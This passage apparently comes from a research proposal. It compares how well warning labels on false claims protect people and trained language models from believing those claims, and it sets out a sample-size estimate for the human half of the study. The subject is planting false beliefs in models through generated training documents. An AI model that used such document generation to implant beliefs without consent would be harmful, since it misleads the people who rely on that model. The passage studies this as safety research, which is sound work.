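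If model leakage is ordinary, labels should reduce belief by similar amounts in people and trained models, for both central claims and incidental facts. If it is unusual, labels should protect people much better than trained models, especially against central claims, but models should use the same labels well when they appear in a prompt. If the comparison is ill-posed, the result should depend on technical choices such as the size of the adjustments, even when leakage without labels is the same.

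The human half would have to be large. If the unlabeled leakage rate is 32 percentage points, detecting a discount of 0.23 with 80% probability would require more than 600 answers about false claims for each label. The actual number would be higher because answers from the same person are not independent. Training documents are cheap by comparison, since Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per claim to generate 40,000 of them.
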